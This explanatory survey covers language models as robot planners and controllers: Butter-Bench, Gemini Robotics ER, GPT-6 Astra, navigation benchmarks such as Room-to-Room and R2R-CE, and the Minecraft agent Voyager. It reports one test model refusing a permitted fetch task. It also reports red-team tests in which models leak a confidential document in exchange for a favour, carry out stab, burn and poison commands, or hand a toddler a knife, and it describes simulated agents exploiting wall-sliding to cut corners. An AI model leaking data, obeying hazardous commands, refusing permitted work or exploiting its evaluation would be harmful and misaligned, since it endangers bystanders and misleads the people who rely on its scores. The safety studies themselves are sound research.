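No model noticed that the user had left. On the waiting task, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Sharrock and colleagues describe these as failures of social understanding. Their system prompt may have contributed a little, since it described the office as very busy and instructed the models to ask questions only when necessary.

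On the route task, models repeatedly picked points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60%, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck, because after enough failed attempts the robot had drifted around the corner and was close enough to finish.

Small movements also caused trouble. While trying to identify the butter, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected the paper bag and rotated for a better view. It overshot, rotated back too far, wrote that it was lost and gave up. GPT-5 chose the same bag after less checking and passed. Claude therefore lost credit under the pass-or-fail scoring because it sought more evidence, although it also never gave an answer.

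Other failures appeared in only one model each. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though its instructions mentioned the tray. Gemini ER 1.5 asked so many questions that it failed three of its five attempts at the whole job.

The robot also drove down stairs. This happened less often after the researchers told the model that it had wheels, but a model trying to photograph the stairs as a warning could still misjudge the distance and drive the robot over the edge. Andon Labs said that the same robot could solve math problems that nobody at the company could.

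Some problems would matter even if the robot moved perfectly. The researchers told the models that the battery was low and offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps because it couldn't make out what was on the screen. GPT-5 refused to send one but told the user where the laptop was.

### Why Andon Labs chose a simple body

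In many household robots, the controller beneath the language model is now a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns images and short instructions into movements. SCOPER separates the controller's mistakes from the planner's by using a scripted controller in a simulator. Sharrock and colleagues separated them on a physical robot by choosing one simple enough not to need a VLA.

They also expected the planner's quality to matter more as controllers improve. It already mattered more on ALFRED's longer tasks. In 2025, robot companies used fairly small language models as planners because small models respond quickly and the tasks in their demonstrations, such as unloading a dishwasher, were limited mainly by movement.

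Butter-Bench leaves out most of what makes housework hard for a robot. The robot does not grasp or open anything, and it carries only what a person puts on its tray, so the model never has to recover from a slipped grasp. Built-in software maps the office, avoids obstacles and finds paths. Even a score of 100% would not show whether a model could handle the drawer tasks in SayCan. The test also covers only one office and one kind of errand, with five attempts per task.

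In early December 2026, Andon Labs' menu of tests listed second editions of two other benchmarks but only the original Butter-Bench. The scores above all belong to 2025 models, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Gemini Robotics-ER: a planner made for robots

Gemini ER 1.5, which came fourth in Butter-Bench, is a Google model adapted for "embodied reasoning", such as judging where objects are and planning a robot's steps. It scored below the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Sharrock and colleagues concluded that this training had not improved practical judgement. The evidence is weak, because the two models differed by only four runs out of 30. Google also had not disclosed which Gemini model it had adapted, and ER 1.5 responded about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. If it was adapted from Flash, the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect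 of model size.

Google has since released two successors. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced version 1.6 in April, with better spatial reasoning and better reading of instruments such as pressure gauges. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics ER 2 together with Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that can control a whole humanoid robot. ER 2 talks to the user and plans tasks that last several minutes, while the VLA moves the body.

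*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that processes continuous video while the robot moves, so it can choose the next step before the current one has finished and react if something slips. SayCan, by contrast, waited for each skill to end before choosing another. Developers can give ER 2 a VLA, a navigation program or any other function as a tool. In one demonstration, it directs Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch a bag of popcorn.

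The published results are Google's own. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than version 1.6 in three set-ups:

- a physical robot under a VLA's control
- a simulated robot under a VLA's control
- a robot that a person moved by remote control, following the model's instructions

The third set-up is useful for testing a planner because a skilled person makes few of the mistakes a VLA makes and can still attempt tasks that need an arm. The announcement's text gives no success rates or trial counts for these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than SayCan's results on 101 instructions.

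It does give figures for judging progress, which Inner Monologue did with a separate classifier. The model placed video frames in the correct one of five stages of a task, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 20% if the stages were equally common. The model scored 91.3% at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough to know that a light bulb is in, but stopping a second late when pouring can overfill a cup.

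### General models take over the arm

ER 2 leaves movement to another model, but in September 2026 people began to let a general language model control the arm as well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee soon had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. It worked from a reference picture and needed five iterations.

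The painting was a single demonstration, but Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report whose title asks whether OpenAI itself is "the OpenAI of robotics", gives later trial counts for two other tasks. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials and fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. Twenty trials per task is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the second task was much harder. A block can land anywhere in the bowl, while the puzzle piece has to line up with its slot, and the model has little sense of contact or force.

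In these trials, Astra chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software worked out the angle of each joint. When someone had Astra control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, the attempt ended after five seconds because the model couldn't respond fast enough.

Skill lists made planning easier in many of the simulated tests, but they did not always help. Toloka, a data company, compared several ways of controlling a physical two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests when it chose from predefined movements using text descriptions. When it steered the robot from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. The text descriptions probably left out information needed to control the arm,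 much as captions did when they replaced images for SCOPER's planners. Steering from images cost about $5 per attempt in model use, and Toropov's team had to adjust the set-up for the model's slow responses.

These were short tasks with one or two objects, closer to a single SayCan skill than to a SayCan instruction. They are good evidence that general models have become capable controllers, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could keep a real kitchen in order for an hour.

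Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, puts language models first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026, after rising only from 17% to 25% in the previous year. Playground reports that most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved and that the robots are still slow. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a simulated humanoid test in November, a month after the company previewed a test with physical arms.

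### Dangerous requests

A planner that controls a robot arm can use it to cause harm. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which the organisation Robocurve gave three models control of physical two-armed robots and asked them to perform five hazardous actions. Across 300 trials, the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were split evenly, each model had 20 per task, so that model probably refused this task every time, and the models refused twice in the other 280 trials. A trial without a refusal did not necessarily end in harm, because a model may attempt a dangerous action and fail.

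Harm can also come from poor perception, as it did when the Butter-Bench robot went down the stairs. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written tests, but in the simulator Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. They attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings, which a written test can't reveal because the description already states what is there.

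## NavGPT: finding the way through a building from written directions

The best-known test of route-finding is Room-to-Room, in which an agent follows written directions through an unfamiliar building. NavGPT, in 2023, used GPT-4 for this task without any navigation training. It reached the goal on 34% of routes, compared with 72% for the best trained navigator of the time. Both scores come from a version of the task in which an agent can't bump into anything, and scores fell sharply when researchers removed that protection. In another test, Butter-Bench, models sent the robot in a straight line towards the kitchen and ignored the walls in between.

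### Room-to-Room

In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) built the task from photographs of 90 real buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. The photographs form 10,800 panoramas, about 2.25 m apart, and the agent can stand only at the points where they were taken.

Anderson and colleagues joined these viewpoints into a graph, a network of points and links. Software linked two viewpoints if they were at most 5 m apart and nothing in a 3D model of the building blocked the line between them. People then corrected the links by hand because the 3D models often missed windows and mirrors. A building has 117 viewpoints on average, each with about four neighbours. To move, the agent picks a neighbour, and the simulator shows it the view from there.

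Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote three sets of directions for each of 7,189 routes, or 21,567 sets in total, averaging 29 words each. A route is four to six moves long and covers about 10 m. To follow one set, the reader climbs the stairs, turns right, goes past the bathroom and stops next to the bed.

The agent succeeds if it chooses to stop within 3 m of the goal. Walking past the goal without stopping counts as a failure, because Anderson and colleagues wanted evidence that the agent recognized that it had arrived. People succeeded on 86.4% of the test directions they tried. Their trained network succeeded on 20.4%, and an agent that turned in a random direction and moved forward five times succeeded on 13.2%.

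### How NavGPT picks a move

Zhou, Hong and Wu (2023), in *NavGPT*, used a language model that read only text, so other models had to put each view into words. At each viewpoint, the system works as follows:

1. The simulator supplies 24 images, covering eight directions at three camera angles (up, level and down).
2. BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, captions each image. GPT-3.5 then merges the three captions for each direction into one sentence.
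3. An object detector finds objects in the images, and the simulator supplies their distances. The prompt lists objects within 3 m.
4. The software adds the neighbouring viewpoints, each with an identifying code, an angle and a distance.
5. GPT-4 reads the written directions, these descriptions and a history of its earlier moves and thoughts. To keep the history short, GPT-3.5 reduces each past viewpoint to one sentence.
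6. GPT-4 writes a thought, as in ReAct, and then either names the code of a neighbouring viewpoint or declares that it has finished.

In one sample from the paper, the agent stands in a small brick room and can move to only two viewpoints. One is 2.03 m away to its right, where there is a staircase, and the other is 1.07 m away behind it, where there is a fireplace and table. Directions that mention stairs make it easy to choose the first.

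On another route, the directions were to leave the kitchen by the door to the right of a large black bookcase. The descriptions of the kitchen didn't include a bookcase, so GPT-4 moved on to look for it. At the next viewpoint, the bookcase was behind GPT-4 and to the left, and GPT-4 went through the correct door.

### Success weighted by path length

An agent could find the bed by wandering through every room first. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore recommended a measure that penalises detours, success weighted by path length:

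SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes (attempts at a route). Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Here are three invented episodes:

| Episode | Shortest path | Path taken | Success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the bed | 10 m | 10 m | 1 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
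| Finds the kitchen after a wrong turn | 12 m | 16 m | 1 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Stops in the wrong office | 8 m | 8 m | 0 | 0 |

The success rate is 2/3, or 67%, and SPL is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0)/3, or about 58%.

The max in the formula matters because an agent can succeed without reaching the exact goal. An agent that stops after 8 m of a 10 m route is inside the 3 m circle, and without the max it would score 10/8 = 1.25.

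ALFRED's path-weighted score uses the same idea but counts actions instead of metres. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL does not count turning on the spot. The same detour also lowers SPL less on a long route than on a short one, so SPL scores from datasets with different route lengths are not comparable. SPL also does not distinguish failures from inefficient routes. An agent that fails half the time but otherwise takes the shortest route has an SPL of 50%, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

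### NavGPT beside trained navigators

Zhou and colleagues tested NavGPT on 783 routes in 11 buildings that the trained systems had not seen:

| Navigator | Trained on Room-to-Room | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | Yes | 35% | – |
| EnvDrop | Yes | 52% | 48% |
| HAMT | Yes | 66% | 61% |
| DuET | Yes | 72% | 60% |
| DuET's network before navigation training | No | 1% | 0% |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | No | 34% | 29% |

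NavGPT did about as well as Speaker-Follower, an early trained system, and far worse than later trained systems. When it reached the goal, its routes were about as direct as DuET's. SPL divided by success rate is roughly 85% for NavGPT and 83% for DuET.

NavGPT came within 3 m of the goal at some point on 42% of routes, but on about 8% of routes it did so and then stopped somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of NavGPT's failure to the translation into text. If no caption mentions the bookcase, GPT-4 cannot know it is there, and the one-sentence summaries of past viewpoints lose more information.

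The researchers tested how the descriptions affected the agent, using the cheaper GPT-3.5 on 216 sets of directions. The agent succeeded on 11% with captions alone, 16% with a list of objects added, and 17% with distances as well. Without distances, it tended to stop as soon as the goal was in sight. The width of each picture mattered about as much. The agent succeeded on 10% with 60-degree views and 17% with 45-degree views, probably because captions of wide views describe the room in general terms and leave out objects.

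### What the graph does for the agent

Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, identified three assumptions in Room-to-Room that make it easier than moving a robot:

- **Known position.** The agent always has its exact location and heading. Working these out indoors is still a difficult problem for robots.
- **Perfect movement.** Choosing a neighbour takes the agent there, past any furniture in the way.
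- **Only walkable choices.** The graph tells the agent which ways are open, even in a building it has never visited.

NavGPT benefits from all three. Its prompt gives the exact angle and distance to each neighbour, every move succeeds, and GPT-4 never has to decide whether a gap is wide enough to walk through. This help can improve the results of even an agent that moves at random. The random agent in Room-to-Room succeeded on 16.3% of routes in the validation buildings. Krantz and colleagues tried a similar agent without the graph. It picked a random direction, took 37 steps forward, and succeeded on about 3% of routes.

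### The same routes without the graph

To remove these assumptions, Krantz and colleagues moved the routes into Habitat, using 3D models of the same buildings. The agent sees colour and depth images from one forward-facing camera and has four actions: move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by 15 degrees, and stop. An average route now takes about 56 actions instead of four to six. The directions still include "turn left", but the agent has to work out how many 15-degree turns to make. Only 77% of the original routes could be transferred, because some 3D models had holes and some had chairs in the way that were elsewhere when the panoramas were made.

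The best agent Krantz and colleagues trained reached the goal on 32% of routes in unfamiliar buildings, with an SPL of 30%. A simpler agent reached the goal on 20% of routes, and on 17% when they withheld the directions, so it had mostly learned what routes usually look like.

Krantz and colleagues then converted their best agent's paths back into moves on the graph and submitted them to the Room-to-Room test. The agent succeeded on 24% of routes, with an SPL of 21%. RCM, a navigator of similar design that had trained on the graph and used it during the test, succeeded on 43%, with an SPL of 38%. The graph's help accounts for only part of this gap, because about a fifth of the test routes are impossible in the 3D models and the conversion distorts some paths. The researchers estimate that these two problems lowered SPL by about 10 points. Adding those points back gives 31%, still 7 points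 below RCM.

The drop for NavGPT was larger. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of NavGPT for continuous space that succeeds on 16.3% of routes, less than half its success rate on the graph. Its SPL is 10.2%, down from 29%.

### Do scores in Habitat predict scores on a robot?

Continuous space is closer to a real building, but an agent that does well there could still fail on a robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested this by running the same navigators in simulation and on a robot. The task was simpler than Room-to-Room because the agent received the coordinates of a goal instead of written directions. It had to stop within 20 cm of the goal.

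They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m room, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator. Nine navigators then drove five routes in each of three layouts, three times per route, both in the simulator and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They made 405 runs in each setting, and the robot runs took about 40 hours.

Each navigator i then has a score in simulation, sᵢ, and a score on the robot, rᵢ. Kadian and colleagues measured how well the simulated score predicts the robot score with the Pearson correlation between them across the nine navigators. A value near 1 means that a navigator with a better simulated score will usually do better on the robot, and a value near 0 means that the simulated score does not help predict the robot score.

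With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, the correlation between success in the simulator and success on the robot was 0.18. Nearly every navigator succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions with walls. An agent that walked into a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping, as characters do in many video games. Over hundreds of millions of training steps, agents learned to cut corners by pressing into obstacles. The simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line went through a wall. On the robot, bump sensors stop the wheels at first contact. One navigator trained with sliding had an SPL of 80% in the simulated room and 61% in the real one.

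Kadian and colleagues then tried different settings and found that the simulator predicted best with sliding off and no random error in the agent's movements:

| Simulator settings | Correlation, success | Correlation, SPL | Pairs of navigators in the wrong order (by SPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 challenge, sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

The improvement is large, but the test covered only nine navigators, one room and one robot. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest correlation on these same navigators, so the correlation would probably be lower for new ones. The low starting correlation is partly an artefact, because the success rates were all near 100% and correlation is hard to measure when values barely vary.

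The later study *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) supports the general point. It used the same measure on robot tasks that included pushing a cube and opening a drawer. Scores on a standard simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with scores on real robots, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. The correlation was 0.895 for a simulation that matched the real set-up.

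The most popular test is R2R-CE, the continuous version of Room-to-Room. According to *SC²-WM* (2026), it still permits sliding and models the agent as a cylinder with a radius of 10 cm. RxR-CE, a similar test with directions in English, Hindi and Telugu, forbids sliding and uses a radius of 18 cm, so its agents collide more easily. Its routes are also much longer, and *MATCH* (2026) notes that they don't always follow the shortest path. R2R-CE scores therefore deserve more caution, especially for navigators that trained in Habitat and could have learned to slide.

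### The best navigators of 2025 and 2026

Language-model navigators are now either zero-shot or fine-tuned on many recorded routes.

*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate* also has 8 billion parameters and uses a single colour camera. Among the zero-shot systems, *AgenticNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a general model call tools for movement, depth and memory. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no map, depth or position. It could only request the current camera image or send a list of small movements, such as 25 cm forward or a 15-degree turn.

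These are R2R-CE results in unfamiliar buildings:

| Navigator | Fine-tuned on routes | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-4 (2023) | No | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| SmartWay with GPT-4o (2025) | No | 29.0% | 22.5% |
| DualVLN (2025) | Yes | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| AgenticNav with GPT-5.5 (2026) | No | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| SpatialAnt (2026) | No | 66.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-RobotNav (2026) | Yes | 72.1% | 66.6% |
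| Robostral Navigate (2026) | Yes | 76.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning (2026) | No | 75.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ultra reasoning (2026) | No | 81.3% | 71.5% |

The zero-shot systems from 2025 on were tested on about 100 routes, while DualVLN and Qwen-RobotNav were tested on the full set. Dai and colleagues report that Astra scored 9.2 points higher than the best of the trained navigators in their comparison, but they left out Robostral Navigate, which trails Astra by only 4.7 points. On 100 routes, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

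Much of the progress in zero-shot navigation comes from the models rather than the software around them. SmartWay's success rate rose from 29% with GPT-4o to 44% with GPT-5.5, and Zhou and colleagues list a rate of 65% with Opus 5.5 in *Embodied Agents Take Control*.

When Astra still fails, it often ends far from the goal. Dai and colleagues ran it three times on the same 100 routes at each level of reasoning. With ultra reasoning, 10 to 13 of its failures in each run ended at least 5 m from the goal. In one failure, the directions described a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. Astra saw a fireplace and pale seating and reported that it had arrived when it was 14.5 m from the goal. In another, it moved forward eight times without any change in the image and eventually ran out of actions. Of the 100 routes, 62 succeeded in all six runs and 8 failed in all six. The other 30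 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, which a person relying on the robot would probably notice.

Dai and colleagues also point out that "zero-shot" means only that they did not train Astra for navigation. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training data, which may include navigation data. The Room-to-Room directions have been public for years.

### Reasoning about the route or following a trained policy

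In NavGPT, GPT-4 reasons about the route by comparing the directions with the captions, writing down an estimate of its position, and picking the next viewpoint. No part of the system was trained on recorded routes. Fine-tuned navigators such as Qwen-RobotNav follow a policy trained on which movements usually follow from a given image and instruction, though they start from a language model and keep its ability to read unusual directions.

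Some systems combine language models with training on navigation data. *NavGPT-2* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2024) left the language model's own weights unchanged and connected it to a navigation network that helps choose the moves. *GroundingVLN* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 188,000 examples that pair images with written reasoning, so the model's reasoning and movements both come partly from navigation data.

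Astra's behaviour looks more like NavGPT's. On one route, it entered a bedroom, checked whether the rooms so far matched the directions, went back to the kitchen and found the correct bedroom on the left. Across the three ultra-reasoning runs, Dai and colleagues counted 44 attempts in which Astra reported a wrong turn or an obstacle and changed course, 23 of which succeeded. Astra did better when directions identified a target by its order, such as "the second room" (95% on 14 routes), than when they placed it relative to a landmark (74% on 13 routes), though the samples are small and the routes differ in other ways.

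A navigation system can include a language model without relying on it to find the way. In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a model small enough to suit a robot. It could judge whether a single view looked like the goal, but it reasoned about routes no better than chance, and its distance estimates hardly varied. They left most of the navigation to the surrounding software, and the resulting system beat four other zero-shot agents on average, though on one of two kinds of directions its lead over the strongest could be due to chance. Thirteen attempts to have the model do more of the navigation produced no reliable gain.

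### On real robots

*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) points out that most navigation tests assume an ideal wheeled robot or a moving point. But legged robots sway, and a humanoid's shoulders must fit through doorways.

Several of the systems above have nevertheless been run on physical robots. Li and colleagues ran AgenticNav on two robots. The Qwen-RobotNav team used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. *Structure over Reasoning* used the same kind of robot, with the model running on a separate computer. Cost and speed are still obstacles for the largest models. Dai and colleagues allowed Astra up to 40 minutes per route, and they say its cost and slow responses currently limit practical use.

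*TANGO* (Shah, 2026) describes a policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into commands for a humanoid robot's 29 joints, so the robot can, for example, adjust its arms and torso to get past obstacles. After training entirely in simulation, the policy controlled a real Unitree G1 as it walked through cluttered rooms.

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach with the same kind of robot. Astra decides what to do by calling ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen the system had never seen, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view, using stored images to remember where it was. Because Astra chooses the destination and the navigation skill handles the walking, the demonstrations give little evidence of whether Astra could steer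 the robot there itself, as it had to in R2R-CE.

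## Voyager: writing programs to explore Minecraft

SayCan's robot could use only skills that people had built beforehand. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, added new skills as it played. It used GPT-4 to choose tasks and write programs to do them, and it kept the programs that worked. Over three runs, Voyager collected an average of 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the best agent its developers compared it with. But GPT-4 received the exact state of the game as text instead of having to interpret the screen, and its programs could call ready-made functions to find a block, walk to it and dig it out.

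### What a player does in Minecraft

Minecraft puts the player in a landscape of cube-shaped blocks, which the game generates for each new world. The player breaks blocks to collect materials and uses them to make tools, armour, food and buildings. The game has no fixed goal. Some players treat killing the Ender Dragon as the end of the game, as a team of four Gemini agents did in 2026, but many never try. Researchers therefore often judge an agent by the items it can obtain.

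Better materials need better tools. To get a diamond, a player who starts with nothing has to:

1. Break some trees, and turn the logs into planks, the planks into sticks, and four planks into a crafting table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks, and use it to mine stone.
3. Make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and mine iron ore.
4. Smelt the ore into iron and make an iron pickaxe.
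5. Dig deep underground, find a diamond and mine it.

Skipping a step wastes the effort spent on later ones. For example, a player who mines iron ore with a wooden pickaxe breaks the block but gets nothing.

### One task, from idea to stored program

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, describe how their agent made a stone shovel, which takes one piece of stone and two sticks. The steps below follow that example, with some details filled in from the paper's general description:

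1. GPT-4 reads a text description of the agent's situation: what it carries, which blocks are nearby, where it is, and which tasks it has completed or failed. The prompt asks for a new and interesting task that is not too hard, in pursuit of "as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 proposes crafting a stone shovel.
2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes general advice on making one. Software turns this advice into a vector and retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions are the closest match, such as one that makes planks.
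3. GPT-4 reads the task, the retrieved programs and a list of basic functions. It writes a plan and then a JavaScript program.
4. The program runs and fails. The game's chat log reports that the agent needs two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks.
5. GPT-4 reads its old program together with these messages and adds a check for planks.
6. After the new program runs, a separate GPT-4 call reads the task and the agent's new state and judges whether the task succeeded. If it did not, this call also suggests what to do differently.
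7. Once the judge accepts the result, GPT-3.5 describes the program in a few sentences, and the software stores it under that description.

A simplified version of the finished program might read:

```javascript
async function makeStoneShovel(bot) {
  if (amountOf(bot, "stick") < 2) {
    if (amountOf(bot, "oak_planks") < 2) {
      await mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 1);
      await craftItem(bot, "oak_planks", 1);
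    }
    await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
  }
  await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
}
```

GPT-4 has up to four rounds to get a program right. If the judge still has not accepted the result, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on, though GPT-4 may propose it again later.

Some failures come from the code rather than the agent's situation. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe" because the agent was carrying acacia wood. Minecraft has no such item, and the program stopped with an error message to that effect. GPT-4 then changed the code to craft a wooden axe.

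Later programs can call the stored ones. A program that smelts iron, for example, calls an earlier program whenever it needs a furnace, so each program can stay short while the behaviour it produces gets longer. Code as Policies also had a model write programs using functions that people supplied, but Voyager's model had written many of its functions itself.

The prompt asks for programs general enough to reuse, but GPT-4 didn't always write them. The paper's examples include a program for mining exactly ten blocks of one kind of rock below a certain depth and another for smelting exactly five pieces of iron. The smelting program checks for a furnace but not for iron or fuel, so it would fail if the agent had neither.

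### What the judge can check

The judge can recognise only outcomes that appear in the text it receives. For a task to mine three logs, two oak logs and two spruce logs count as success. For a task to kill a zombie, a piece of rotten flesh in the inventory is proof, because zombies drop it. Wang and colleagues report that the judge sometimes missed such clues, for example failing to recognise string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

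Voyager's prompt for generating new tasks rules out placing, building, planting and trading, because checking them may require seeing the screen. Since Voyager chooses its own tasks and judges its own work, it could otherwise add programs to its library that don't do what their descriptions say.

This also makes Voyager's tasks unusually easy to verify, because the inventory shows exactly what the agent has. SCOPER's planners had to decide from images whether a pot was in the cabinet or beside it, and they often got this wrong.

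### Results over three runs

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations each time. In each iteration, GPT-4 writes or rewrites a program. The researchers gave three other agents the same limit and told them to explore and collect as many items as possible. One used ReAct and another used Reflexion, both of which were also tested on ALFWorld. The third was AutoGPT, a popular program that has a language model split a large goal into smaller ones.

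Counting the items that the paper lists for each run gives:

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 | 62.7 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 | 19.3 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |

Voyager's worst run collected more than twice as many different items as AutoGPT's best, so its lead is unlikely to be luck, even with only three runs each. Similar items counted separately, such as the spruce, birch and oak planks in Voyager's third run, but the same rule applied to every agent.

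Voyager also traveled 2.3 times as far as the baseline agents. They often stayed in one area, which limited what they could find.

The paper's other main measure is how many iterations an agent needed to make its first tool of each material:

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without stored programs | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
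| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool. The claim that Voyager reaches tool levels "up to 15.3× faster" comes from wooden tools, which took AutoGPT an average of 92 prompting iterations and Voyager 6. Voyager was 8.5 times faster for stone tools and 6.4 times faster for iron.

AutoGPT's figures are too uncertain for such exact ratios. Its average for wooden tools has a spread of plus or minus 72. The paper reports that AutoGPT made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but the list of items from its first run contains no tools. The average for iron is 135 plus or minus 103. If the second number is a standard deviation, three values of 160 or less could not produce it, so perhaps at least one run continued past the limit. Voyager was clearly faster than AutoGPT, but it is hard to say by how much.

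Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs. This shows that Voyager can make one, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

### Four new tasks in a new world

To find out whether the stored programs were useful outside the world where Voyager had written them, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and asked for four items. GPT-4 first split each request into subgoals. Each agent had three attempts at each item and at most 50 iterations per attempt. The table gives the number of successes, with the average number of iterations in brackets:

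| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 of 3 (19) | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Voyager without stored programs | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's programs | 1 of 3 (39) | 1 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

ReAct and Reflexion also failed every attempt.

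Voyager's library mostly saved time, cutting the number of iterations by 22% to 47%. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AutoGPT went from 0 to 4 successes when it could use Voyager's programs, which is better evidence that the programs are useful in themselves.

These tasks were new but similar to the old ones. None of the four items is on the lists from the exploration runs, but similar items are, including a water bucket, a clock and a diamond sword. A diamond pickaxe requires the same long preparation as a diamond sword and differs mainly in the last recipe.

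In 309 tests of Voyager's retrieval, the right program was among the five retrieved 96.5% of the time and the closest match 80.2% of the time.

### Which parts mattered

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items it found.

Choosing tasks at random instead of with GPT-4 cut the number of items Voyager found by 93%, to about four. The random tasks came from 101 items that Voyager had obtained at some point, so the agent could easily be told to get iron armour before it had a pickaxe. ReAct and Reflexion found about as few items, which suggests that much of Voyager's advantage over them comes from having suitable tasks in a suitable order.

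A fixed list that a person wrote also did worse than GPT-4's choices. But the list had only ten steps, from mining three logs to mining one diamond, and an agent that follows the shortest route to a diamond won't pick up many kinds of item on the way. The comparison is therefore little evidence about whether GPT-4 would beat a person trying to write a list for collecting many kinds of item.

Removing the judge cut the number of items by 73%. One reason is that, without a judge, Voyager could not tell when a program had worked, so it spent four iterations on every task. This meant that 160 iterations were enough for only 40 tasks. With a judge, a task that succeeds at once takes one iteration. GPT-6 Astra also did better on SCOPER-bench when it was told whether its last action had worked.

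Without the library, Voyager found items at a similar pace early on but levelled off later. This is probably because an early task such as making planks needs only a few lines of code, while a later one may need most of the earlier tasks as steps.

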